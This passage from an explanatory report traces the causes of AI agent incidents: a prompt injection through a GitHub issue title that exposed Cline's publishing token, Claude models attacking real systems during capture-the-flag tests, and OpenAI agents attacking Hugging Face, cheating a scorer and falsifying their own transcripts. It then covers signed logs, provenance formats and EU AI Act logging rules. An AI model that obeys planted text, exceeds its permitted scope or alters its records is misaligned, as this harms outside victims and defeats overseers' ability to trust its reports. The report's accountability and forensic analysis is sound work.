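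Outsiders could confirm the dates and the irrelevant replies. Grok gave these replies to many people who had asked about unrelated things, so text planted by one user was an unlikely cause. But a faulty model update that xAI then withdrew could have produced the same sudden start and stop. The public evidence pointed to xAI without showing whether the prompt or the model was at fault. xAI was both operator and provider, so no second company had a copy of the prompt to check against xAI's account.

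xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, as IT-Online reports. This lets outsiders follow later changes, but they still have to trust that the live service uses the published text. A prompt published after the reversal also can't show what Grok received on 14 May.

xAI's explanation is believable as far as the prompt goes, since it puts the fault inside the company and fits the timing. The word "unauthorized" is harder to accept on trust, because it shifts blame from the company to an unnamed employee. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Whether the employee had permission affects who should answer for the replies. It does not affect their cause,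 which was the operator's prompt either way.

In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the chatbot's instructions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University. He was not surprised, because language models initially train on unfiltered online data, and he thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. If he is right, the prompt and the training both contributed. Running the same model with and without the directive could have tested this.

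### Planted text in a GitHub issue

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and other issues people open on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the software copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. The unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours.

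LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog's account of the cause, in which the attacker planted an instruction in an issue title, the agent followed it, and the attacker thereby got the token (a password for software) needed to publish the release. The people closest to the case documented most, but not all, of these steps.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes his tests on his own copy of Cline's repository, where Claude obeyed the planted title in every attempt. The tests showed that the attack could work, but not that anyone had used it against Cline. After more than five weeks of unanswered messages, Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within about half an hour.

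Someone else had already tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI investigation tool and a public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue, number 8904. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the "i" in the real name, had opened it on 28 January. The title was an instruction to the agent to install a software package, with wording taken from Khan's publicly visible tests. The account closed the issue within minutes and retitled it "user error".

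The copied wording could easily have made Khan a suspect. The AI Incident Database reproduces his denial that he had openly tested the attack on Cline's own repository, and Bargury distinguished Khan's accounts from the attacker's. Stylometry would have been misleading because the text was largely Khan's but someone else had planted it.

| Step | Evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody planted an instruction in issue 8904 | Archived copy of the deleted issue | Bargury |
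| Claude obeys instructions of this kind | Tests on a copy of the repository | Khan |
| Cline's agent obeyed issue 8904 | Inference from the order of events | Bargury |
| Somebody interfered with Cline's nightly release process | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February | Khan |
| Somebody obtained the publishing token | An anonymous email to Khan claiming to have working credentials, and the later release | Khan and Cline |
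| Somebody used the token on 17 February | The published package | Cline |

The third row matters most for attribution, and the best evidence for it would be a log of the agent's run on issue 8904. Khan called the agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the weakness and the use of a stolen token. Its explanation of the weakness covers what an attacker could have done with an issue title, but not what the agent did on 28 January.

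Bargury attributes the whole sequence to the glthub-actions account with high confidence. The archived issue supports this for the attempted injection. It is weaker evidence for the release, which came 20 days later, after Khan had publicly described the method. Bargury also could not recover the files the package would have downloaded, although his list of evidence marks one of them as recovered. Injected text would still be the cause if a different attacker used the same weakness. The main rival explanation is that someone stole the token in an unrelated way, but the signs of interference with the release process make that less likely.

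Cline also drew a wrong conclusion from its internal records. It deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active, then checked its work on a page that showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. On 11 February, Cline assured Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. Khan had forwarded the anonymous claim that the credentials still worked, which was correct.

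A stranger supplied the harmful instruction, but Cline had let strangers write into the prompt of an agent that could run commands. Cline had also left a warning unanswered. Removing either the instruction or the agent's ability to run commands would have blocked this route to the token.

### Claude models on the real internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during "capture the flag" exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a mock target and find a hidden piece of text. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left them connected. Nobody had ordered an attack on the real victims, and no outsider had planted an instruction.

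*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two searches of Anthropic's records. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

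The open connection was an operator-side error in all four cases, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The table shows the other circumstances.

| Model | Further problem in the set-up | Conduct | Result of reruns with changed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Hints that the internet was real did not reduce harmful actions; a direct statement stopped the original plan |
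| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account | A notice forbidding access reduced contact with the company from 69% to 23% of reruns |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system, then stopped on recognising a real company | Never stopped within ten turns when the company was made to look fictitious, compared with 5.5% of reruns with the text unchanged |
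| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Tried repeatedly to give up, then broke into an outside system | Not tested |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real systems in the belief that they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about what it believed. The configuration error explained how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued despite growing evidence that those systems were real.

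Anthropic investigated this for Mythos 5 by showing separate copies of the model each tool result by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described its surroundings as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. The copies and the original saw the same tool results, so the difference must have come from the rest of the transcript.

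Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from the step where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful actions stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, weakening that belief should have made harmful actions less common.

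But the model's belief about whether the host was real did have some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have given too little weight to the possibility of real harm, while still responding when it was certain the host was real.

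Opus 4.7's behavior depended largely on whether access appeared to be permitted. Its reasoning described the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access made a large difference and an explicit note in the user's message stopped all contact. The operator's failure to set limits was therefore an important part of the cause. Reminders of its limits also affected Mythos 5, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

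The research model's decision to stop would have looked reassuring without the reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each ten turns, it would have stopped within 100 turns about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances were independent, and the attack could have lasted much longer if they were not. In another test, Anthropic told the model how to end an impossible task without penalty. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target, so a better-designed exercise might have prevented this incident even with the internet connected.

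Anthropic also gave the transcripts to other models. At the step where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it went ahead in about 77% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. This is good evidence that something about Mythos 5 contributed. But at the key step in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time. The newer models were also continuing another model's transcript, so these rates do not measure how often they would have reached the same point on their own.

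The rates for Mythos 5 also varied between experiments, from 45% to 77% at the same step. The experiments differed in length and in their criteria for harm. Anthropic, which used AI graders for most of this work, advises more caution about absolute rates than about comparisons within one experiment.

Despite the mistake in July, Anthropic still trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to questions more than the other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But those answers changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that the answer was private. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, a tool's output described them as real. These tools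 can produce false details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the behaviour in its training data and found no single root cause. While developing Mythos 5, however, it had trained one version with early tasks designed to teach the model appropriate limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the version without them more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's poor conduct.

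In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks than the one Anthropic had removed averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst. The released model averaged 4.1. Because the task sets differed, this gap doesn't measure the effect of removing the original set.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and many of them attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI identifies an unreleased research model as the main driver. It also invited METR to study the agents' behaviour, and METR brought in a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

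METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three researchers over six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages to the transcripts, they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

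Each agent's instructions set a separate hacking exercise and restricted the agent to one specified weakness in its target. They did not call for an attack on Hugging Face. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to complete that way, which their designers had not intended. Many agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and they recognised that this was outside their task.

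The agents also influenced each other. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many had read requests and assignments from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. Such messages work like injected text, except that another of the operator's own agents wrote them. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

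Reruns without the messages might have shown how much the messages mattered. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. METR's account of why the agents joined therefore depends largely on the agents' reasoning and the order of events. In July, Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from the same kind of evidence.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the record show a different tool call from the one they ran. They wanted to fool the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Every example METR found was a small, obvious test, but the researchers could not rule out subtler changes. Investigators usually assume that an agent cannot alter its trajectory log, but they could not safely assume that in this case.

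The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. A human team would have made fewer errors but could not have covered the material in six days.

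### Whether agents "went rogue"

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators should begin with what managers knew and did rather than with the agents' behaviour. Its reasons are that a model's outputs result from human decisions and that calling the agents "rogue" helps the company defend itself.

Their evidence is a timeline drawn mainly from OpenAI's disclosures. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board on 26 May and did not shut them down. After a security alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. It made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The last active copy of the research model was still running on 29 July, 64 days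 after the first warning.

Nguyen and colleagues' entry for 27 June is misleading. It mentions 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, but METR's figures cover a different board, which agents started on 8 July after OpenAI had wiped an earlier one. They therefore do not show how much OpenAI could see in June. Nguyen and colleagues' main argument does not depend on these figures, because the decision to restart the tests after a serious compromise is strong evidence of a management failure, whatever the size of the earlier board.

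The management failure only partly explains the attack. Anthropic's tests show that models can behave very differently in the same faulty environment. If Anthropic had only disconnected the internet, Mythos 5 might have behaved just as recklessly elsewhere. In simulated coding work outside cybersecurity, it tried to leave its permitted environment in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

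Studying the model can also reveal management decisions. Anthropic investigated the model's conduct and so learned that its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 had probably mattered. An investigator who looked only at network settings and security alerts would have missed this. But the objection applies well to METR's terms of work, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and how the behaviour arose in training. METR's report therefore could not have drawn conclusions about most of the decisions in the timeline.

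### Companies investigating themselves

Internal access was most valuable when investigators could rerun the original model from the original transcript. Without those reruns, Anthropic's July explanation might have stood, because the models' own reasoning supported it. An outsider with only the victims' records could have established what the attackers did to the victims' systems, but not that a sentence about permission would have stopped Opus 4.7.

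The company that controls this evidence has an interest in the result, so findings that embarrass it are more credible than those that help it. Anthropic replaced an explanation that had partly excused its models with one that blamed them and its own training choices. Outside checks are more necessary for its more favourable conclusions, such as that the models did not try to conceal their actions and are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it. It also agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, with access to further transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

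OpenAI gave METR unusual access but set many of the terms. It chose the dates the investigation covered, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR says that the report mentions every important redaction and that it took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

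METR has asked for more access in future cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and that it sees value in experiments that remove parts of that data to measure their effect. Such experiments could help establish where a model's conduct came from, but only the provider has the data and the means to retrain the model.

Investigators also need to choose which records they see. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Almost any agent in that sample would appear to have been involved, so METR could not tell from it what share of the agents on the message board had joined the attack or how the others had behaved. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the board, and METR substantially revised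 its report as a result.

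## Signed records, provenance formats and logging rules

OpenAI chose which transcripts METR saw, and Rathbun's operator chose which files to release. Outsiders could not fully check whether anyone had edited those records first. Operators can use cryptography to make later edits detectable, but only if they set it up before an incident.

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. A secure hash function also makes it practically impossible to find another text with the same hash.

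In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here are three entries from the invented mail assistant's log, with made-up hashes of four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, assistant opens email 4471 from an unknown sender | 0000 | 7c1a |
| 2 | 09:15, model asks to send a letter accusing customer 208 of fraud | 7c1a | e05b |
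| 3 | 09:16, mail server accepts the letter | e05b | 31f9 |

At 09:20 the firm's software sends the latest hash, 31f9, to an outside timestamping service. The service, which never receives the log, signs the hash together with the time and returns the result as a receipt.

A month later, an administrator changes entry 1 to show a routine message from a colleague, to hide that the assistant obeys strangers' emails. The hash of entry 1 is now b2d4, but entry 2 still contains 7c1a, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The administrator can repair it by recalculating entries 2 and 3, which takes a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in 90ac, which doesn't match the 31f9 on the service's receipt.

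Deleting entry 3 would not cause a mismatch inside the chain, because the chain would then end at e05b. Only the receipt would expose the deletion. A chain that never leaves the firm's computers therefore protects against accidents and clumsy edits, but not against a competent administrator. Signing each entry with the firm's private key doesn't solve this, because an administrator who has the key can also sign altered entries.

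Log entries written since the last receipt can still be changed. If the firm submits a hash only at midnight, an administrator who notices the letters at 09:30 has more than fourteen hours to alter the log. Submitting one every few minutes takes few resources, because each hash is only a short string.

A receipt shows that the entries existed by 09:20, but not when the software wrote them. The software can establish the earliest time they could have joined the chain by copying each receipt into the next entry. If entry 1 contains a receipt from 09:10, nobody could have calculated entry 1's hash before then, so all three entries joined the chain between 09:10 and 09:20.

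A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log, submit hashes of both and later produce whichever version suits it. The outside service can prevent this by keeping each agent's hashes in a single numbered series and showing investigators the whole series.

### True, complete and unaltered

A sound hash chain proves that nobody changed a record after the firm lodged its hash, but not that the record was true. It would have preserved the false tool calls that some of OpenAI's agents put into their transcripts. It would also preserve a forged sender address if the mail software recorded one.

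A chain also does not prove that the log is complete. Numbering the entries can reveal that somebody removed one, but an event the software never logged leaves no gap in the numbers. The administrator could switch off logging for an hour or run a second copy of the assistant without it. Investigators need records from elsewhere, such as the mail server's or the model provider's, to detect such omissions.

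Hashing protects records only from the moment it begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators hash and timestamp the records they collect. Rathbun's operator came forward six days after the attack on Shambaugh, and a hash made that day would have preserved any edits from the previous six days. If the operator had lodged a hash of the persona file every day, Shambaugh could have checked whether the released file was the one in force during the attack. He still wouldn't have known what the operator had told the agent in private messages, unless those were in the chain too.

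A hash chain makes the other evidence in a log more reliable, but does not by itself favour the operator, the model or injected text as the cause. In the earlier example, a log entry showing that the assistant had opened the stranger's email appeared in 60% of incidents caused by injection and 6% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 10. If one firm in ten would forge a missing entry to blame a stranger, the entry would appear in 64% of injection incidents and 15.4% of the others, and the ratio would fall to about 4. If the firm had lodged the log's hash before any customer complained, forgery would be much less likely and the ratio would return to nearly 10.

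### Labelling the source of each passage

The three entries above show that the assistant opened an email before it wrote the letter. To trace the letter's causes, an investigator also needs to know the source of every passage in the context window. The software could store a record like this for the stranger's email.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Run 612, passage 7 | Lets later entries refer to exactly this passage |
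| Channel | Tool result, inbox | Distinguishes outside text from the system prompt and the user's messages |
| Sender | Address shown, with the result of the mail server's authenticity check | Helps to identify who sent the text |
| Document hash | Hash of the complete original email | Shows whether a surviving copy is the one the assistant opened |
| Portion used | First 12,000 of 15,300 characters | Shows what reached the model |
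| Derived from | Nothing | For a memory entry, gives the passages it came from |

The software that assembles the context window should fill in the channel, because it fetched the text and has a direct record of its source. If the model did the labelling, it might mislabel a planted email that claimed to be from the manager.

The identifier has to be specific to one run, since "message 12" on Monday and "message 12" on Tuesday may refer to different emails. Yun and colleagues found in banking tests that language models readily guess at a missing link, and conclude that the table connecting identifiers to records should be kept with the records.

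The last field in the table helps investigators trace poisoned memory. If the assistant saves the stranger's instruction as a memory entry, the software records that the entry came from run 612, passage 7. When the assistant loads the entry weeks later and writes the accusation, an investigator can follow the reference back to the email. The field is less helpful if the assistant wrote the entry after reading twenty emails, because the software would list all twenty as possible sources.

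### Provenance and content credentials

PROV is a general format for such histories, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a standard in 2013. As Yun and colleagues note, it describes entities, activities, agents and the relations between them. An "agent" in PROV is anyone or anything with some responsibility for what happened, so the term covers people and organisations as well as software. In the poisoned-memory version of the mail case, a PROV record might contain these relations:

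- The inbox run used the stranger's email and generated a memory entry.
- The memory entry derives from the email.
- The letter-writing run used the memory entry and the system prompt, and generated the letter.
- The assistant carried out both runs on behalf of the firm.

An investigator can trace the letter back along separate paths to the operator's system prompt and the stranger's email, so PROV helps separate operator text from injected text. But "used" means only that the run had access to the text, so the investigator would still need a rerun to test whether the email affected the letter. PROV can record which model carried out a run, but not whether training made that model prone to false accusations.

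The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a format for content credentials. These are signed statements about how a file, such as a photograph or a PDF, was made and edited. A hash ties the credentials to the file, so anyone can detect a later change to its contents.

If the firm's software attached credentials to every letter, a customer could check that the software had signed the accusation. A valid signature would be evidence against forgery by an outsider, and the credentials might name the AI tool involved. They would not normally contain the system prompt or the emails the assistant had read, so they could not show whether the operator, the model or injected text caused the accusation. Missing credentials mean little, because people can strip them from a file or lose them by copying the words into a new email. A watermark in the wording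 would survive that copying.

### Signed instructions and agent identifiers

An operator can sign the system prompt and other standing orders with a private key. The software checks each signature, labels text with a valid signature as operator instructions, and logs the text's hash and which key signed it. A stranger who writes "instruction from the manager" in an email cannot produce a valid signature, so the log would separate the operator's text from the stranger's.

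The model might still obey the stranger, because it receives only text, without the keys needed to check a signature. A signature prevents harm only if other software enforces it, for example by refusing to send any accusation of fraud without a signed order that permits one. The order should also include an expiry date and the task it covers, so that nobody can reuse an old order for a different purpose.

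Signing would be especially useful for files that both the operator and the agent can edit. If Rathbun's operator had signed their own edits with one key and the agent's software had signed the agent's edits with another, the persona file's history would show who had added the lines about free speech and not standing down. The operator would have to keep the first key away from the agent, which could otherwise sign its own edits as the operator's.

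A valid signature shows that somebody with the key approved the text, but not that the text caused the harm. A firm could produce a genuine signed prompt containing only "be blunt with late payers", and an investigator would still have to work out how much that line had contributed.

An agent identifier is a name or number that an agent attaches to its messages and requests and that somebody can link to its operator. If the attack traffic had carried a signed identifier, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI at once. If each running copy had carried its own identifier, the company might also have been able to tell the actions of several hundred agents apart.

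Identifiers mainly help find the operator. They can also help rule out a human impostor, if the agent's software signs every genuine message and the impostor has only the mailbox password. An impostor who controls the whole computer could probably use the signing key as well. Malicious operators have a reason to leave identifiers off, so a missing identifier is not evidence that a person wrote the message. Identifiers also cannot distinguish the influence of the firm's prompt from that of the stranger's email, because the assistant carries the same identifier whichever one it followed.

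### Model version attestation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, stored documents and serving conditions that produced it. They say investigators need this capability and do not yet have it. Without it, a regulator who tests a model after an incident usually cannot verify that it is the same model that was involved in the incident.

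They do not specify a mechanism. One possibility is for the provider to return a signed receipt with every response:

receipt = provider's signature on (hash of request, hash of response, model version, settings, time)

In the mail case, the request contains the complete context window. If the firm deleted the stranger's email from its copy, the hash of the altered request would not match the receipt. The firm could also use the receipt to show that it had not invented the email after the customers complained, and the provider would not have to keep the text.

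Such a receipt would help an investigator distinguish injected text from operator text only if the firm had kept the request, since nobody can recover a long text from its hash. It would also help indirectly to determine whether the model or its input was responsible, by showing which model version to use for reruns. But the investigator couldn't do those reruns if the provider had already retired that version.

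Outsiders would also have to trust the provider's statement of the version. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they are running, which could reduce the need for trust, but an independent party would still have to check which model the measurement belongs to. Trust is a bigger problem when one company is both operator and provider, as xAI was in the Grok incident. Receipts would then be much more credible if the company had deposited their hashes with an outside service.

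The provider can sign only what it receives. If part of the context came from a search of the firm's document store, the firm would have to record the store's state separately. A full attestation in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's sense would therefore usually need records from both the provider and the firm.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data software records about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for one call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. As of April 2026 both had the status "Development", so developers could not yet treat them as stable standards.

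The conventions require only the operation type and the provider's name for every model call. They also require the requested model's name if it is available, and the random seed if the request includes one. They recommend recording the name of the model that answered, the response's identifier, the temperature and the token counts. Messages, system instructions and tool descriptions are "Opt-In", so software that follows the conventions does not capture them by default.

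With default settings, the firm's records might show that the assistant sent 9,000 tokens to a particular model at 09:15 and received 300 in reply. They would not include the stranger's email or the firm's line about bluntness. An investigator could establish that a call took place but could not tell what had prompted the accusation.

The records are much more useful with content capture on. The software must then list the messages in the order it sent them to the model, and each tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it. This distinguishes tool output from the user's messages and the system prompt. But the software may filter or shorten messages, and the fields for a model call do not include an email's sender or a document's hash, so the firm would have to add those itself.

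Even the recorded provider name can be wrong. According to OpenTelemetry, many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so the software records the provider based on the information it has. The field for the model that answered is better evidence, but it is also just a name that the provider hasn't signed.

### ISO/IEC and NIST

ISO/IEC 24970, a dedicated standard for AI system logging from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, was still a draft in 2025. Their published standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), calls for event logs at least while a system is in use, but leaves much of the detail to each organisation. It is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

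Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite two older standards for handling digital evidence, ISO/IEC 27037 and 27043, and a forensic guide from NIST, the US standards institute. These documents explain how to preserve short-lived evidence and record who has handled it. They do not describe prompts, retrieved text or tool-call records in any detail, so a firm could follow them carefully and still fail to save the context window.

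NIST started work specifically on agents in early 2026. In January it asked for public comments on agent security, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The paper's subjects include linking an agent's actions to the person or organisation behind it. Such links would help identify an operator, but the paper does not require anyone to keep logs.

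### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, these include systems used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure. An assistant that writes to late payers is not obviously on that list, and MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to volunteer projects, almost certainly isn't.

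The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The firm would therefore probably be the provider if it had built its mail assistant on another company's model. If it had bought the assistant ready-made, it would be the "deployer".

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems (text on EUR-Lex). The duties most relevant to attribution are now as follows.

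| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other laws | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers must keep their logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and authorities | Same dates |
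| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but the practical effect is disputed |

The Omnibus postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in a different chapter, and the postponement does not mention it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. However, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when the EU's institutions reached their provisional agreement.

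Article 73 arguably has little effect before December 2027, whatever its formal start date. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Operators of agents often replace the model, so many could quickly lose the exemption if regulators treat a new model as a significant design change.

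### What Article 12 leaves unspecified

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that make a system traceable enough for its intended purpose. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the AI Act does not specify which data to record. A firm could argue that a list of calls and errors is enough, or conclude that it has to save every prompt.

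Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The fields include the period of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the results. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* wrongly presents the list as a requirement for high-risk systems in general.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, delegation and oversight. In the mail case, a record of every prompt would not show whether an employee had read the accusation before approving it or had clicked through fifty letters in a minute.

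The table below compares the fields an attribution needs with what the conventions and the Act require.

| Needed for attribution | OpenTelemetry model-call fields | Article 12, for most high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Full context window | Opt-in | Not specified |
| Channel of each passage | Partly, in opt-in messages | Not specified |
| Sender and document hash | No field | Not specified |
| Tool calls and results | Opt-in, in messages | Not specified, though some may count as relevant events |
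| Model version | Name of the model that answered, recommended | Not specified |
| Settings for a rerun | Seed if used; temperature recommended | Not specified |
| Proof against later edits | No field | Not specified |

An operator can therefore follow the conventions and plausibly argue that it complies with Article 12 while keeping almost none of the evidence needed to tell its own instructions from a stranger's. Guidance or the eventual European standards could fill some of these gaps. According to Cooley, most of the high-risk rules were postponed mainly because the standards were unfinished.

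The amended Article 25 may help before an incident, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the model supplier, on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. A firm could use that agreement to ask for signed receipts and advance notice of model changes. Article 25 is also among the postponed rules, but firms can already negotiate such terms.

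### Reporting serious incidents

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

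The reporting test concerns the AI system as a whole, so a provider must report the harm whether the system prompt, the model or a planted email caused it, and doesn't need to know which before reporting. Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For an agent, that should mean preserving the prompt, memory and model version before anyone changes them.

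A false accusation of fraud might not count as a serious incident under the Act. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The customers would probably have to rely on the last category. The Commission published draft guidance on such questions in September 2025, but the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in summer 2026.

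Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The rules for these models have applied since August 2025. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones.

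The Omnibus also gives the AI Office stronger powers to obtain evidence. The Office can order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and retain relevant data, and it can copy records during an inspection. These powers cover systems a company has built on its own general-purpose model, as xAI did with Grok, and some systems within very large online platforms. If another unexplained prompt change affected Grok in the EU, the AI Office could order xAI to preserve the prompt's history. But it could not recover records xAI had already deleted, so routine logging still matters.

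### Privacy and cost

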